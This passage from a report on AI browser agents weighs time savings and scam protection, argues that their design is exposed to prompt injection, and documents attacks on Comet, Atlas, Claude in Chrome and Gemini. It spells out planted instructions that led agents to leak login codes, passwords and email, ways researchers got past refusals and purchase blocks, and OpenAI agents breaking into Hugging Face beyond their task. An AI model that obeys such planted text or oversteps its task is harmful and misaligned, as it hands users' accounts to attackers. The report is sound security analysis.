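The most favourable estimate of time saved again comes from Perplexity. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the company's products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. It pairs sessions that began with almost identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for Search. The paper estimates that a matched task took 36 minutes with Computer and 269 minutes for a person using Search alone, a reduction of 87%. Users expressed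 dissatisfaction 55% less often per query with Computer.

If these estimates are even roughly right, agents save a lot of time on some kinds of office work. The saving may well be smaller for someone using an AI browser, because Computer is a different product from Comet and the person in the comparison had only Search to help. Two people may also type the same opening request when one needs a single figure and chooses Search, while the other wants a finished report and chooses the agent. Counting the hours it would take to produce that report by hand as time saved includes work the first person would never have done.

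PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the data are the company's own. The result may still be correct, but an independent group would need comparable records to check it.

### Users with disabilities

An agent that is slower than most people could still be valuable to someone who finds a mouse painful to use or cannot easily read a crowded form. That person's alternative is to spend their own time and effort on the task or ask somebody for help. This benefit is plausible, and it may be the largest that agentic browsing offers any group.

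Yang, Yonack and colleagues used no demographic information, so their usage study cannot show whether disabled people adopt Comet more often or rely on it for different tasks. The benchmarks score finished work, so they don't measure whether a disabled user could direct the agent and correct it. Checking the agent's work may be harder than directing it. In KNOWS, Comet often got the layout of its documents and slides wrong, which a blind user would have particular trouble noticing. A useful study would recruit people with different disabilities and compare the agent with the assistive software they already use.

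### Whether an agent can protect its user from scams

An agent could plausibly make its user safer. People shop in a hurry and often judge a website by its appearance. An agent could check every shop's web address, search for complaints about the seller and compare the price with other shops' prices, all without getting bored. It might then refuse to pay a fake shop that had fooled its user.

To provide this protection, the agent has to treat the user's own request with suspicion. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from an imitation Walmart store. In some runs, the agent filled in the stored address and card and paid within seconds, without asking the user to confirm. A person might also have been fooled, but would have had to find a card or approve the use of a saved one, and might have glanced at the address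 bar while doing so.

Iqbal explains that agents are exposed to this kind of deception because browser safeguards assume a human sees each page and performs each action. A browser displays a site's address and asks permission before some sensitive operations, but when an agent takes over, the human may see neither the address nor the page. The shop's owner controls what the agent receives from the page. Manipulative page elements can exploit the same weakness. In research Iqbal cites, pop-ups and other injected elements diverted web agents at high rates.

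A fake shop differs from prompt injection in that it does not need any hidden instructions. The agent does what the user asked, at a shop that does not deserve the user's trust. Defences designed for injected text may therefore miss it. Iqbal's own system, for instance, restricts what outside content on a page can make an agent do, but it assumes that the website itself is honest. (A later section covers such defences.)

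The Walmart test is good evidence that an agent can fall for an obvious scam, but weak evidence of how often this happens. "Some runs" might mean a few or nearly all of them, and the account gives no rate for people shown the same store. The frequency matters because security companies that sell protection against such fraud have a commercial reason to publicise failed runs. Later versions of Comet may also behave differently.

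To test properly whether agents protect users from scams, researchers would have to show the same pages to agents, to unaided people and to people using an ordinary browser with its built-in warnings. The pages should include real small shops as well as fake ones, because an agent that refused every unfamiliar seller would avoid all the scams but be useless for shopping. Until an agent does better than the other two groups on such a test, users have no good reason to count scam protection as one of its benefits.

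### Supervision, correction and the net gain

Delegating a task also takes effort. The user has to explain what they want, perhaps watch the agent work, check the result and fix any mistakes. *Work Agents* (2026) proposes judging agents by how much work people accept as correct and complete, relative to the total human and computing effort required. It cites a study in which capable AI tools made experienced software developers slower.

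Whether an agent saves time depends on its success rate and how much supervision it needs. Suppose a task takes *T* minutes by hand, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the user spends *s* minutes on instructions and checking. If the user notices every failure and then does the task by hand, the average saving is *pT* − *s*. For a 20-minute task and a success rate of 55%, close to the best result in EverydayBench, the user saves time only if instructions and checking take less than 11 minutes. At 97%, the limit is just over 19 minutes. This formula overstates the benefit if the user misses a mistake, since the consequences can be far worse than having to do the task by hand, and understates it if a failed attempt leaves a useful draft.

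Researchers disagree about how *s* changes as tasks grow. A talk notice from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes the framework behind the second Perplexity study, in which delegating to an agent takes more initial effort than using a conversational assistant but less for each further step. On this view, people should delegate their longest tasks, since the effort of writing the instructions is spread over more work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that human effort instead grows in proportion to the task, because a person has to specify, verify or correct the decisions that the agent's existing knowledge does not cover, and a task twice as long contains about twice as many of them.

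An example with invented times combines both effects. The user spends two minutes on instructions for any task, and checking takes a quarter of the time the task would take by hand. With a success rate of 55%, delegation saves time on tasks that would take more than about seven minutes by hand. At 35%, roughly the rate for tasks across several sites in the *NorthCUA Technical Report*, it saves time only on tasks longer than 20 minutes. Below 25%, it never saves time. Agents fail most often at the long tasks people would most like to hand over, so a higher success rate on short tasks is not enough to show whether an agent is worth using.

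Measurements of supervision time are hard to find. Jeremy Yang, the lead author of both Perplexity studies, writes in a newsletter post about the second one that people with agents spend less time running a task and more time specifying goals and checking outputs. That doesn't show how much time they still spend. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports on 31 people who tried Operator or Manus, another commercial agent, while thinking aloud. All were new to such tools, and each did two tasks in a one-hour session, both with an agent. This design can show what confuses beginners, but not how long the same work would have taken without an agent or how an experienced user would fare.

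A study measuring the time saved directly would give the same people comparable tasks with and without an agent, in random order. It would time everything they did, including checking and repairs, and have someone else judge the results. It would have to run for weeks, because people learn which tasks to delegate and may check less carefully as they come to trust the agent. Less checking would show up as a time saving at first, and the missed errors might not appear until a wrong order arrived or a colleague replied to an email the user had never read.

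## The argument that a browser agent is unsafe by design

The agents in the benchmarks made their mistakes without anyone trying to cause them. Security researchers have a further worry, that a stranger could cause mistakes on purpose and choose what the agent does next. Many of them trace this danger to the way browser agents are built, so a better version of the same design would still have it. They put the case in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

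1. The agent reads content that strangers can write.
2. The model inside it cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
3. The agent acts with the authority of the user's logged-in sessions.
4. It can send information out or change things.

If all four are true, anyone who controls part of one page that the agent reads may be able to use the user's accounts. Such an attack can still fail, since a model will ignore many planted instructions.

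### A hotel search that ends in the mailbox

Suppose a user who is signed in to webmail asks an agent in the same browser to compare prices at three hotels in Lisbon. An attacker has posted a review of one of the hotels that includes instructions for AI assistants to copy a recent email, which supposedly contains a discount, into a form on a website the attacker runs.

When the agent opens the hotel's page, the harness passes the review to the model with everything else. If the model treats the reviewer's request as part of its task, it proposes opening the mailbox. The harness opens it, and the mail site accepts the session cookie and shows the inbox. The model then reads an email, goes to the attacker's form and types in the email's text. The attacker does not need to know the user, break into the hotel's website or find a flaw in the browser.

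This attack requires every premise. It fails if the agent never reads the review, the model does not act on it, the user is logged out of webmail, or the agent cannot send anything to the attacker's site.

Users cannot avoid text from strangers by keeping to reputable websites. Iqbal cites research that found content from third parties, such as advertisers, on 92% of web pages. Among the thousand most popular sites, the median site had 66 third parties. These third parties bring in others, so a site's owner may not know who supplied everything on the page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts as other places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions. A developer could restrict an agent to a few trusted pages, but the agent would then be of little use for tasks such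 as finding a hotel.

### Why a model can confuse instructions with data

An older attack, SQL injection, works in a similar way. SQL is the language a website's software uses to query its database. If the software pastes a visitor's search term straight into a query, the visitor can type SQL instead, and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text, so the database cannot treat that text as a command.

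In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles commands and stored values differently, but a model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, a hidden line in the CV telling it to approve the candidate arrives in the same sequence as the recruiter's request. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give the recruiter priority, but the model still has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

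In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) says he named "prompt injection" after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees that the two are similar but warns that the comparison leads developers to expect the same kind of fix. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix is unavailable because ordinary language lacks a grammar like SQL's, which lets software separate code from data.

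Two papers from 2026 claim to prove that perfect protection is impossible under certain conditions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* considers models that represent instructions and outside content in the same way, with no enforced boundary between them. Part of its argument is that people can phrase one instruction in endlessly many ways, so no finite amount of training can guarantee that a model will handle them all.

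*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper, which rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Let *D*(*x*) be the rewritten form of prompt *x*, and call a prompt safe if its risk score is below a threshold *τ*. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged and must be continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. Now take a series of safe prompts that come ever closer to a prompt *b* with a score of exactly *τ*. The wrapper changes none of the prompts in the series, so by continuity *D*(*b*) = *b*. But *b* is not safe, so the wrapper has let through something it should have altered. (The proof assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps, which guarantees that such a *b* exists.)

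The theorem proves only that some borderline prompt must get through, and it does not cover systems that can reject an input outright, as a harness can. Both papers support the premise that models cannot always separate instructions from data, but neither shows how often models fail to do so.

Training might therefore make confusion so rare that it hardly matters. The best evidence for this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Willison (2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But the test used only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Neither figure covers new kinds of attack. Willison wants more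 independent confirmation, and a browser agent also reads a wider range of material than a programming agent.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because a planted review stays on the page for every agent that visits. If 10,000 agents read it and one in a thousand follows its instructions, the attacker gets into about ten mailboxes. This is why Willison calls 99% protection "a failing grade" in application security.

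### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer scientists called this kind of misuse of authority the "confused deputy" problem. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics in a system folder, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's notes about errors. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

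The compiler was a deputy for both its user and the system. It had authority from each, but no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. A browser agent can be in a similar position. The hotel reviewer has no right to open the user's mailbox, but gets the agent, which has access, to open it.

The company changed the system so that the compiler could specify which authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy argues that capabilities would have worked better. A capability identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so a user who wanted notes written to the billing file would have had to supply a permission they did not have. An agent is harder to fix in this way. The compiler's programmers knew which files it opened for itself and which for its user, but a model has to infer from text whose request it is carrying out, and the attacker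 may have written some of that text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to limit what a confused one can do. One of his rules, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that a model processing someone's content should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that had read the review could do only what the reviewer could, so it could not open the mailbox.

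Limiting what the agent can do is a strong answer to the design argument when the task allows it. Hotel prices are public, so a user comparing them loses little by following OpenAI's advice to run the agent logged out. But many of the tasks people give Comet are on sites that require an account, where a logged-out agent can do very little.

Email is the hardest case because strangers can write to the user. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for a summary of unread messages, and one of them contains an instruction to forward tax documents to the attacker. OpenAI also showed a real test in which its automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. Restricting the agent to a single website would not prevent either attack, because a mailbox contains the hostile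 text, the private data and a way to send messages.

### How an agent gets round the same-origin policy

Browsers define a page's origin by the scheme (such as https), host name and port number in its address. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one page can read data from another only if all three match, so the browser separates even the http and https versions of the same site. The policy does not restrict users. Wang and colleagues explain that a user who copies text from one site and pastes it into another has authorised the transfer.

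A browser agent moves information between sites the way a person does. In the hotel attack, it opens the inbox and types into a form, as the user might. The same-origin policy allows both steps because no script on the attacker's site requests data from the mail site.

A web page can contain a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, and the browser's same-origin policy stops code in the frame from reading the page around it. But Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Comet all read both the page and the frame when asked about a page. If such an agent obeyed instructions in the advertisement, it could copy private text from the surrounding page into a form inside the frame. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study of seven products, concludes that in such cases the policy is only as strong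 as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

The other assistants were more restricted when the researchers tested them in early 2026. Firefox's assistant gave the model only the text of the main page and could not type or click. Copilot in Edge could read several tabs but could not act on pages. The design argument therefore applies much less to AI browsers that only answer questions than to browser agents. A planted sentence can still cause these browsers to give a wrong answer.

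Stored conversations can also carry false information from one site to another, even without a hidden instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank website and later asks the assistant for the bank's phone number. If the assistant has stored the fake site's number without its source, it may give the user the fraudster's number.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes such weaknesses to inadequate isolation and compares them with two older attacks. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run with a trusted site's authority. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes the browser send a request to another where the user is signed in. The defences against these attacks do not transfer easily to agentic browsers. Iqbal points out that websites counter cross-site scripting by removing code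 from what visitors submit, but a planted instruction in plain English contains no code to remove.

Complete separation between sites would also prevent tasks that people want done. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks the agent to email a summary of a news article, so the agent must read one site and write in another. They call this crossing "a core execution path" of browser agents. A later section covers agents that some researchers have designed to check each transfer between sites.

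An agent can also move data between sites when nobody is attacking it. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize a page in a text box on that page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the agent may include the frame's private contents, which the user never asked it to share. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider chooses the goal. In a more serious case of agents exceeding their task, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident the company describes in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Filtering out strangers' text would not stop an agent from overreaching on its own, but giving it less authority would limit the damage from both overreach and prompt injection.

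### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can reach an agent with all three may be able to steal the data. Willison advises users to avoid the combination, since nobody knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

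Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers. Its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties: (A) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (B) it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and (C) it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three without restarting with an empty memory should be supervised. The table shows which premise each part of the two frameworks would remove.

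| Premise | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The hotel search without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads strangers' text | Untrusted content | A | The agent sees only pages from trusted sources |
| The model confuses instructions with data | Accepted as a fact | Accepted as a fact | The model always ignores the review |
| The agent has the user's authority | Private data | B | The agent runs logged out |
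| The agent can send or change things | External communication | C | The agent reports prices but cannot book or send |

The Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm, because an attacker may want to change something without stealing any data, as in the resignation letter example. Willison welcomed this addition but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent without private data could still flood a hotel with false bookings.

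Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant much like the one in the hotel example. The assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask a person before making a reservation or paying a deposit. It is also not allowed to visit web addresses it has made up. An agent can sometimes change its permissions during a task. For example, it could search the open web first, then permanently switch off outside communication before reading the user's private files.

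Communication is hard to switch off because every request for a web page sends the page's address to a server. Anthropic had restricted the addresses that Claude's chat assistant could open, but still allowed it to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site whose links spelled out names one letter at a time. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

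Human approval is also a weak substitute for removing one of the three properties. In another Anthropic test that Willison reports, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among a programming agent's ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. However, Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks rather than human approval, and people may look more carefully at a payment than at a programming command.

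### People are deceived too

In December 2025, while Atlas was still on sale, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem with online scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away). The admission is credible because it was awkward for a company selling a browser agent, although the post also promoted OpenAI's defences. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

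Employers let human assistants read their email even though a fraudster could fool those assistants. If deceiving an agent is comparable to deceiving a person, the design argument may set too high a standard, and an agent might be acceptable once it was about as hard to deceive as a careful person. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading.

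An assistant can be useful even if it can sometimes be fooled, as the comparison with people suggests. But browser agents differ from people in two important ways. A person comparing hotels is unlikely to take orders from a reviewer, while an agent might. An attacker can also buy access to the same agent, try different wordings in private until one works, and then use that wording on everyone who has the agent, whereas a fraudster cannot practice on a copy of a human victim. Agents should therefore be judged by how much harm a deceived agent does across all its users, as well as by how easily an attacker can deceive it once.

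### From possible harm to probable harm

The four premises show that an attack can happen, but a user also needs to know how likely it is. That depends on how many attackers write instructions for agents, how often agents read those instructions, how often the model follows them, and what the user's accounts contain. The design argument doesn't include estimates of any of these. According to his blog, Willison himself told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

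A lack of large losses in the early years is only mildly reassuring. David C recalls that security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become core to many websites. He fears the same pattern as companies build language models into most of their software. Attackers have more reason to target browser agents as more people use them, so a low rate of harm among a few early users may not last.

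The damage that a single successful attack can do also matters. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, it may be a poor use for a language model. The risk is probably tolerable for a logged-out agent comparing hotel prices, since a planted review could do little more than spoil the comparison. An unsupervised agent with access to a mailbox is much harder to justify, because whoever controls the mailbox can often reset the passwords of the user's other accounts.

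## Attacks demonstrated on released products

Security researchers have carried out attacks much like the hotel example on Comet, Atlas, Claude's extension and the assistants in Chrome and Edge. The successful attacks had two main causes. Sometimes the model followed instructions that a stranger had planted in an email or a web page. In other cases, a programming mistake let a stranger's command reach the agent as if the user or the developer had sent it. A programmer can correct such a mistake, but training can only make a model less likely to follow planted instructions.

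### A Reddit comment and a screenshot

In July 2025, engineers at Brave found that a Reddit comment could make Comet give away a user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib describe the demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security*. The attacker put instructions in a comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opened the discussion and clicked Comet's button for summarising a page. Comet then looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, and read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, which gave the attacker enough to take over the account.

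Comet sent the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave's report, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published its findings a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that an attacker could also hide instructions in an image. The user took a screenshot of a page containing faint blue letters on a yellow background and asked Comet a question about it. A person would hardly notice the letters, but Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model with the question. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss them. Brave also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden instructions somewhat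 better but followed visible ones as soon as the user asked it to open the page. Brave's timeline gives no date for a fix in either product.

Brave had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet because Brave was building a similar agent for its assistant, Leo. Most of the other researchers in this section work for companies that sell browser or AI security, and they may not have reported failed attempts. These findings are still good evidence that an attack worked on a particular version, especially when the developer or a third party reproduced it. But Brave did not report how many attempts its attacks took, so Comet users cannot tell from its findings how likely such an attack is to succeed.

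### A calendar invitation that opened a password vault

A password manager is an attractive target because it can unlock most of a person's other accounts. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with one, 1Password, whose extension could sign users in while Comet worked on their behalf. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes what an attacker could do with this arrangement. (Zenity is a company that sells security for AI agents.)

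The attacker sent a meeting invitation with ordinary details at the top and instructions much further down. When the user asked Comet to handle the meeting, it opened 1Password's website, where the extension signed in automatically. Comet then displayed a stored password and sent it to the attacker by opening a web address that contained the password. In a longer version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself and collected the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires on any new device. The user saw only a message that Comet had completed the task.

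The attack required the 1Password extension to be unlocked, which was common because the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours in the setup Zenity Labs tested. A second login factor would have kept the attacker out of the stolen account, but it would not have stopped Comet from reading individual passwords.

1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but in January 2026 it added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to have the extension ask before filling in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users ban the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers the ban the strongest of these measures because it applies whatever the model has read. But users had to set up the ban and 1Password's new options themselves, so those who knew little about the danger were less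 likely to have them.

In a companion attack, a calendar invitation made Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that the researchers got past the block twice by writing the file's address in a different form. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix* dates the report to 22 October 2025, the first fix to 23 January 2026 and a further patch to February. The model followed the invitation, and a mistake in the block then let it reach the files.

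### Atlas from launch to closure

Security experts were already warning about Atlas two days after its release (Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change what the agent did, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI had restricted Atlas more tightly than Perplexity had restricted Comet. In agent mode, Atlas could not use saved passwords or open files on the computer, as Futurism noted at the time. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Zenity later called Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it had tested, and chose it as a target for that reason.

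Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks that began with a comment under a popular post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment sent Atlas to a website the researchers had built, which presented their instructions as steps in the sign-up. In one attack, Atlas then opened WhatsApp and sent a phishing message from the user's account to every contact. In the other, it filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

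Atlas had several checks that depended on a model's judgement, including one that looked for suspicious pages and an instruction telling the agent to ask before sending a message. The researchers got past all of them by making the attack look like part of what the user wanted. They tried for a couple of days but could not get past a rule in Atlas's code that kept the agent from clicking the final purchase button. The rule did not cover other ways to buy, so they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

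OpenAI received the report in January 2026 and acknowledged the risk in February. It did not issue a patch. Zenity Labs accepts that there was no single fault to correct, since agents are designed to read content and act on it. Zenity published the findings in August, the same month OpenAI closed the browser.

### An email that Claude read

Zenity published a similar attack on Claude in Chrome at the same time. The attacker sent an email that looked like an invitation to coffee but contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent messages, Claude ran the attacker's code on the open page, using the extension's tool for running code on pages. The model refused code that looked malicious, so the researchers disguised theirs as a common software component.

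The code copied the user's Gmail inbox and sent it to the attacker. It also monitored the inbox for login codes, which let the researchers take over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude itself. It shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, who would have kept access even after the user changed their password.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls this a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim only has to make an ordinary request. That is accurate for the email theft, which worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, because the extension did not require approval to run code. In that mode, though, the Google Drive attack worked only if the user approved a plan that mentioned Drive, and an attentive user might have wondered why a summary of emails needed Drive.

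Zenity's researchers sent Anthropic two reports, in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic closed the first as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme. In August, Zenity said the risk remained. Zenity gave no success rate, so its result does not contradict the test of Claude Code described earlier, in which every injection attempt failed.

### Commands from the wrong sender

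In August 2025, the browser security company LayerX reported an attack called CometJacking, which used a link to send commands to the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet let people start a conversation by opening a web address that contained a question. When a user clicked the attacker's link, Comet presented the text in it to the model as the user's own request, so the model could not refuse it as a stranger's command. LayerX used such links to copy messages from a connected email account and to collect calendar invitations. Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving, but it missed data that the assistant had first converted to another format.

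Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", even though a stranger received someone's email in the demonstration.

Atlas had a comparable fault in its address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. The security company NeuralTrust found that Atlas could treat text that resembled a web address but wasn't a valid one as a command from the user. According to Futurism, NeuralTrust advised OpenAI to have Atlas refuse ambiguous text instead of passing it to the agent. LayerX found that a malicious link could make a logged-in user's browser add hidden instructions to ChatGPT's memory, as Particle.news' *Security Researchers Uncover Critical Flaws in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports. Because ChatGPT's memory belongs to the account, the instructions carried over to the user's other devices.

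Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a flaw in Chrome's Gemini panel that an attacker could exploit without the model doing anything. It is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The panel loads the ordinary Gemini website but gives it extra powers, such as reading local files. The attacker first had to get the user to install a malicious extension with permission to change web traffic, which ad blockers also have. Once the user opened Gemini, the extension could insert its own code into the panel. That code could turn on the camera and microphone, read files and take screenshots of other tabs. Google reproduced the flaw and fixed it in early January 2026, about ten weeks after Unit 42 reported it.

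In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security showed that one technique, which Weizman named BragJack, worked on five products: Gemini in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. As Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026) explains, each agent accepts commands from a page or component that its developer controls. A malicious extension alters that page and gives the agent a complete prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to rely on the model following instructions hidden in content. In Comet, the agent opened the victim's email, summarised it and sent the summary to an address Weizman chose.

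The five companies paid Weizman $20,500 in total, according to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*. The payments suggest that they accepted his findings. Google and Perplexity each paid $7,000, and Anthropic paid the least, $600. Weizman knew of no real attacks that used the technique.

### Three openings in Claude's extension

Such a fault can remain after several fixes, as it did in Anthropic's extension. The extension at first accepted commands from any web address ending in claude.ai. Koi, another security company, found that one of these addresses hosted a CAPTCHA component with a flaw that let outsiders run code on it. Any website the user visited could invisibly load the component and use it to send Claude a prompt, without further action by the user. Anthropic then limited the extension to commands from the main claude.ai address, in a version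 that BeyondMachines dates to 15 January 2026.

Other extensions can also run code on the main claude.ai page, which left a second opening. Claude's extension checked which site a command came from but not which program sent it. In April, LayerX used an extension with no special permissions to make Claude share a file from Google Drive, send an email and copy private code from GitHub. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed and described Claude as a confused deputy.

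In May, Anthropic released an update that added approval steps, but LayerX found a way to start Claude in a mode that skipped them. Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from CyberScoop, which published *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*.

Anthropic also limited outside commands to nine fixed tasks, so another extension could no longer give Claude its own prompt. But the security company Manifold found that an extension could still start any of the nine by imitating a mouse click, and three of them read the user's email, latest document or calendar. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had switched on "Act without asking", Claude proceeded without approval. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the fault was still there. Anthropic had not patched it by 14 July.

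### Which faults the developers fixed

According to The Hacker News, Koi reported the CAPTCHA flaw to Anthropic on 27 December 2025. On the same day, Zenity first reported to Anthropic that instructions in an email could control Claude. Anthropic fixed the CAPTCHA flaw in 19 days but closed Zenity's report without a fix.

OpenAI's record is similar. Zenity also found AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker email instructions to a hidden agent in a victim's ChatGPT account. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI learned of the flaw on 4 June 2026 and had fixed it by 8 June. But it had no patch for the attacks on Atlas after seven months.

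| Attack | Main cause | Reported | Developer's response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Reddit comment | Model followed planted text | July 2025 | Fixes in July and August 2025, later found incomplete | Chaikin and Sahib |
| Comet, password vault | Model followed planted text | November 2025 | Stricter checks and optional site bans, February 2026 | Zenity Labs |
| Atlas, comment on X | Model followed planted text | January 2026 | Acknowledged in February, no patch | Zenity Labs |
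| Claude in Chrome, email | Model followed planted text | December 2025 | Closed as "informative" | SecurityWeek |
| Comet, crafted link | Software fault | August 2025 | Marked "Not Applicable" | LayerX |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | Software fault | October 2025 | Fixed in January 2026 | Unit 42 |
| Claude in Chrome, other extensions | Software fault | April 2026 | Partial fix in May 2026 | LayerX |

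Developers can fix a software fault completely, but they don't always do so. Perplexity dismissed one such fault, and Anthropic left part of another unfixed through eight releases. Against planted text, developers mostly offered better detection, more confirmation requests and limits on where the agent could go. Better detection makes known attacks harder, but researchers often find a new wording or hiding place. Limits in code are more dependable, but only if the developer has thought of every route to the same result.

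Attacks that exploit a software fault also tend to require more from the attacker than planting text does. ClaudeBleed and the Gemini flaw both depended on a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which is much harder to arrange than a comment on Reddit. Unit 42 points out that malicious extensions are less rare than they sound, since criminals have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and sent malicious updates to people who already had them.

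### Whether an extension or built-in panel is safer

The risk of planted instructions remains when agents move from standalone browsers to extensions and side panels. Zenity reports successful attacks on two standalone browsers (Comet and Atlas), one extension (Claude in Chrome) and two built-in assistants (Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge). In one attack, a single click added false entries to the browser's history, which the agent later read as facts about the user. Gemini then deleted servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, Copilot revealed the whole browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to private code. The attack worked in standalone browsers and built-in assistants alike because all three agents could read the history and act on it.

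An extension is somewhat more exposed to software faults than a standalone browser because it runs in the user's everyday browser, alongside every other extension they have installed. A newly installed standalone browser probably has fewer extensions, at least initially. This advantage is modest, though, because people can add extensions to Comet too, and BragJack worked there.

An attacker who gains control of a built-in panel can do more damage than one who controls an extension, since the browser may give the panel access to the camera or local files. But the same company makes the panel and the browser, so it can fix both together. Google fixed the Gemini panel in January, and Microsoft fixed the BragJack flaw in Edge in early July. Anthropic was slower to fix the flaws in its extension, but one company's record may reflect its priorities more than any weakness of extensions in general.

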